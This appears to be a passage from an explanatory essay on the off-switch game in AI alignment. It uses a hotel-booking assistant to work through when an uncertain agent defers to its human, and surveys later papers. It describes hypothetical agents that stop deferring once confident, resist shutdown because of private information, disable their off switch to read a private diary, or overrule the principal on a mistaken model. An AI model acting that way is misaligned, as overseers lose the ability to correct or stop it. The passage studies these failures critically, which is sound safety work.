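The assistant therefore asks, because its only aim is her payoff and her answer is the best evidence it can get. Asking helps only if her answer depends on what she wants. If a power cut stopped the assistant half the time regardless of the room's value, waiting would be worth only 1, and it would do better to book at once.

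People make mistakes, so suppose Ana gives the wrong answer with probability p. Asking is then worth

0.6 × (1 − p) × 10 − 0.4 × p × 10 = 6 − 10p

At p = 0.4 this falls to 2, the same as booking at once, and for higher p the assistant should ignore her. Sometimes we want an assistant to do that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

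The incentive to ask also shrinks as the assistant learns. If the assistant gives probability q to Ana wanting the room, and Ana errs with probability p (5% in the table), booking at once is worth 10(2q − 1) and asking is worth 10(q − p). When q is at least one half, asking is better only if p is less than 1 − q, which means Ana must be wrong less often than the assistant would be if it booked at once.

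| Assistant's probability that she wants the room | Booking at once | Asking first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 8.5 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 9.5 |

Once the assistant is certain of Ana's payoff, it gains nothing by asking her if she never makes mistakes, and it does worse by asking if she sometimes does. An agent that has learned all it can about the human's payoff has no further use for the human's corrections. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference.

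Hadfield-Menell and colleagues get a more general condition by assuming that the robot's belief about the payoff follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Its gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how much more likely the human is to allow an act as the act gets better, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how well the human's choices track the payoff. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random.

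Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations, the robot helped the human most when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. For example, an assistant with no idea what Ana likes wouldn't know which hotel to ask her about.

Later papers extend the game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) makes the robot uncertain about both what the human prefers and whether the human will act rationally. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human's rationality is limited, the robot's uncertainty is necessary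 but not sufficient for it to leave its off switch alone.

Private information can also undermine deference. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown. Suppose the assistant knows that the last train is cancelled and Ana doesn't. If she rejects a hotel because she expects to sleep at home, her answer is poor evidence of what she wants. The assistant could tell her about the train, but that takes time, and she has to trust it.

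The agent may also be able to learn the payoff without asking the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that such an agent might disable its off switch, find out what it needs to know, and only then decide. If Ana's assistant could learn with certainty from her private diary whether she wants the hotel, reading it would be worth 6, while asking someone who errs 5% of the time would be worth 5.5. In the model, the assistant has no reason to avoid the diary unless Ana's payoff includes her privacy.

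A more serious problem is that the assistant may be certain of the wrong thing. Suppose it assumes that Ana cares only about price and speed, when she mostly wants comfort. It will interpret every objection as evidence about price or speed, or else as a mistake. After enough trips it may be confident enough to overrule her, and more evidence won't help, because it never considered that she might want comfort. The agent that drugs people to satisfy them fails in the same way. *Corrigibility Transformation* makes the related criticism that the off-switch game assumes an agent that tries to maximise the human's payoff, and that nobody knows how to build one reliably.

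The game refutes the strongest version of the anti-naturalness argument, because its ideal planner defers without any special rule about off switches. Better planning alone doesn't make it stop deferring, but it will stop if it learns enough about the principal's payoff or believes that the principal makes too many mistakes. This deference therefore can't provide the safeguard Yudkowsky wants, which has to hold even when the agent is both confident and wrong.

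How long the uncertainty lasts depends partly on the principal. Parents know far more than their small children and overrule them about vaccinations, but they still stop what they are doing when a child cries, because the child knows better where it hurts. Similarly, an assistant that knew far more about travel than Ana might keep asking whether she felt well enough to leave, long after it had stopped asking her which train to book.
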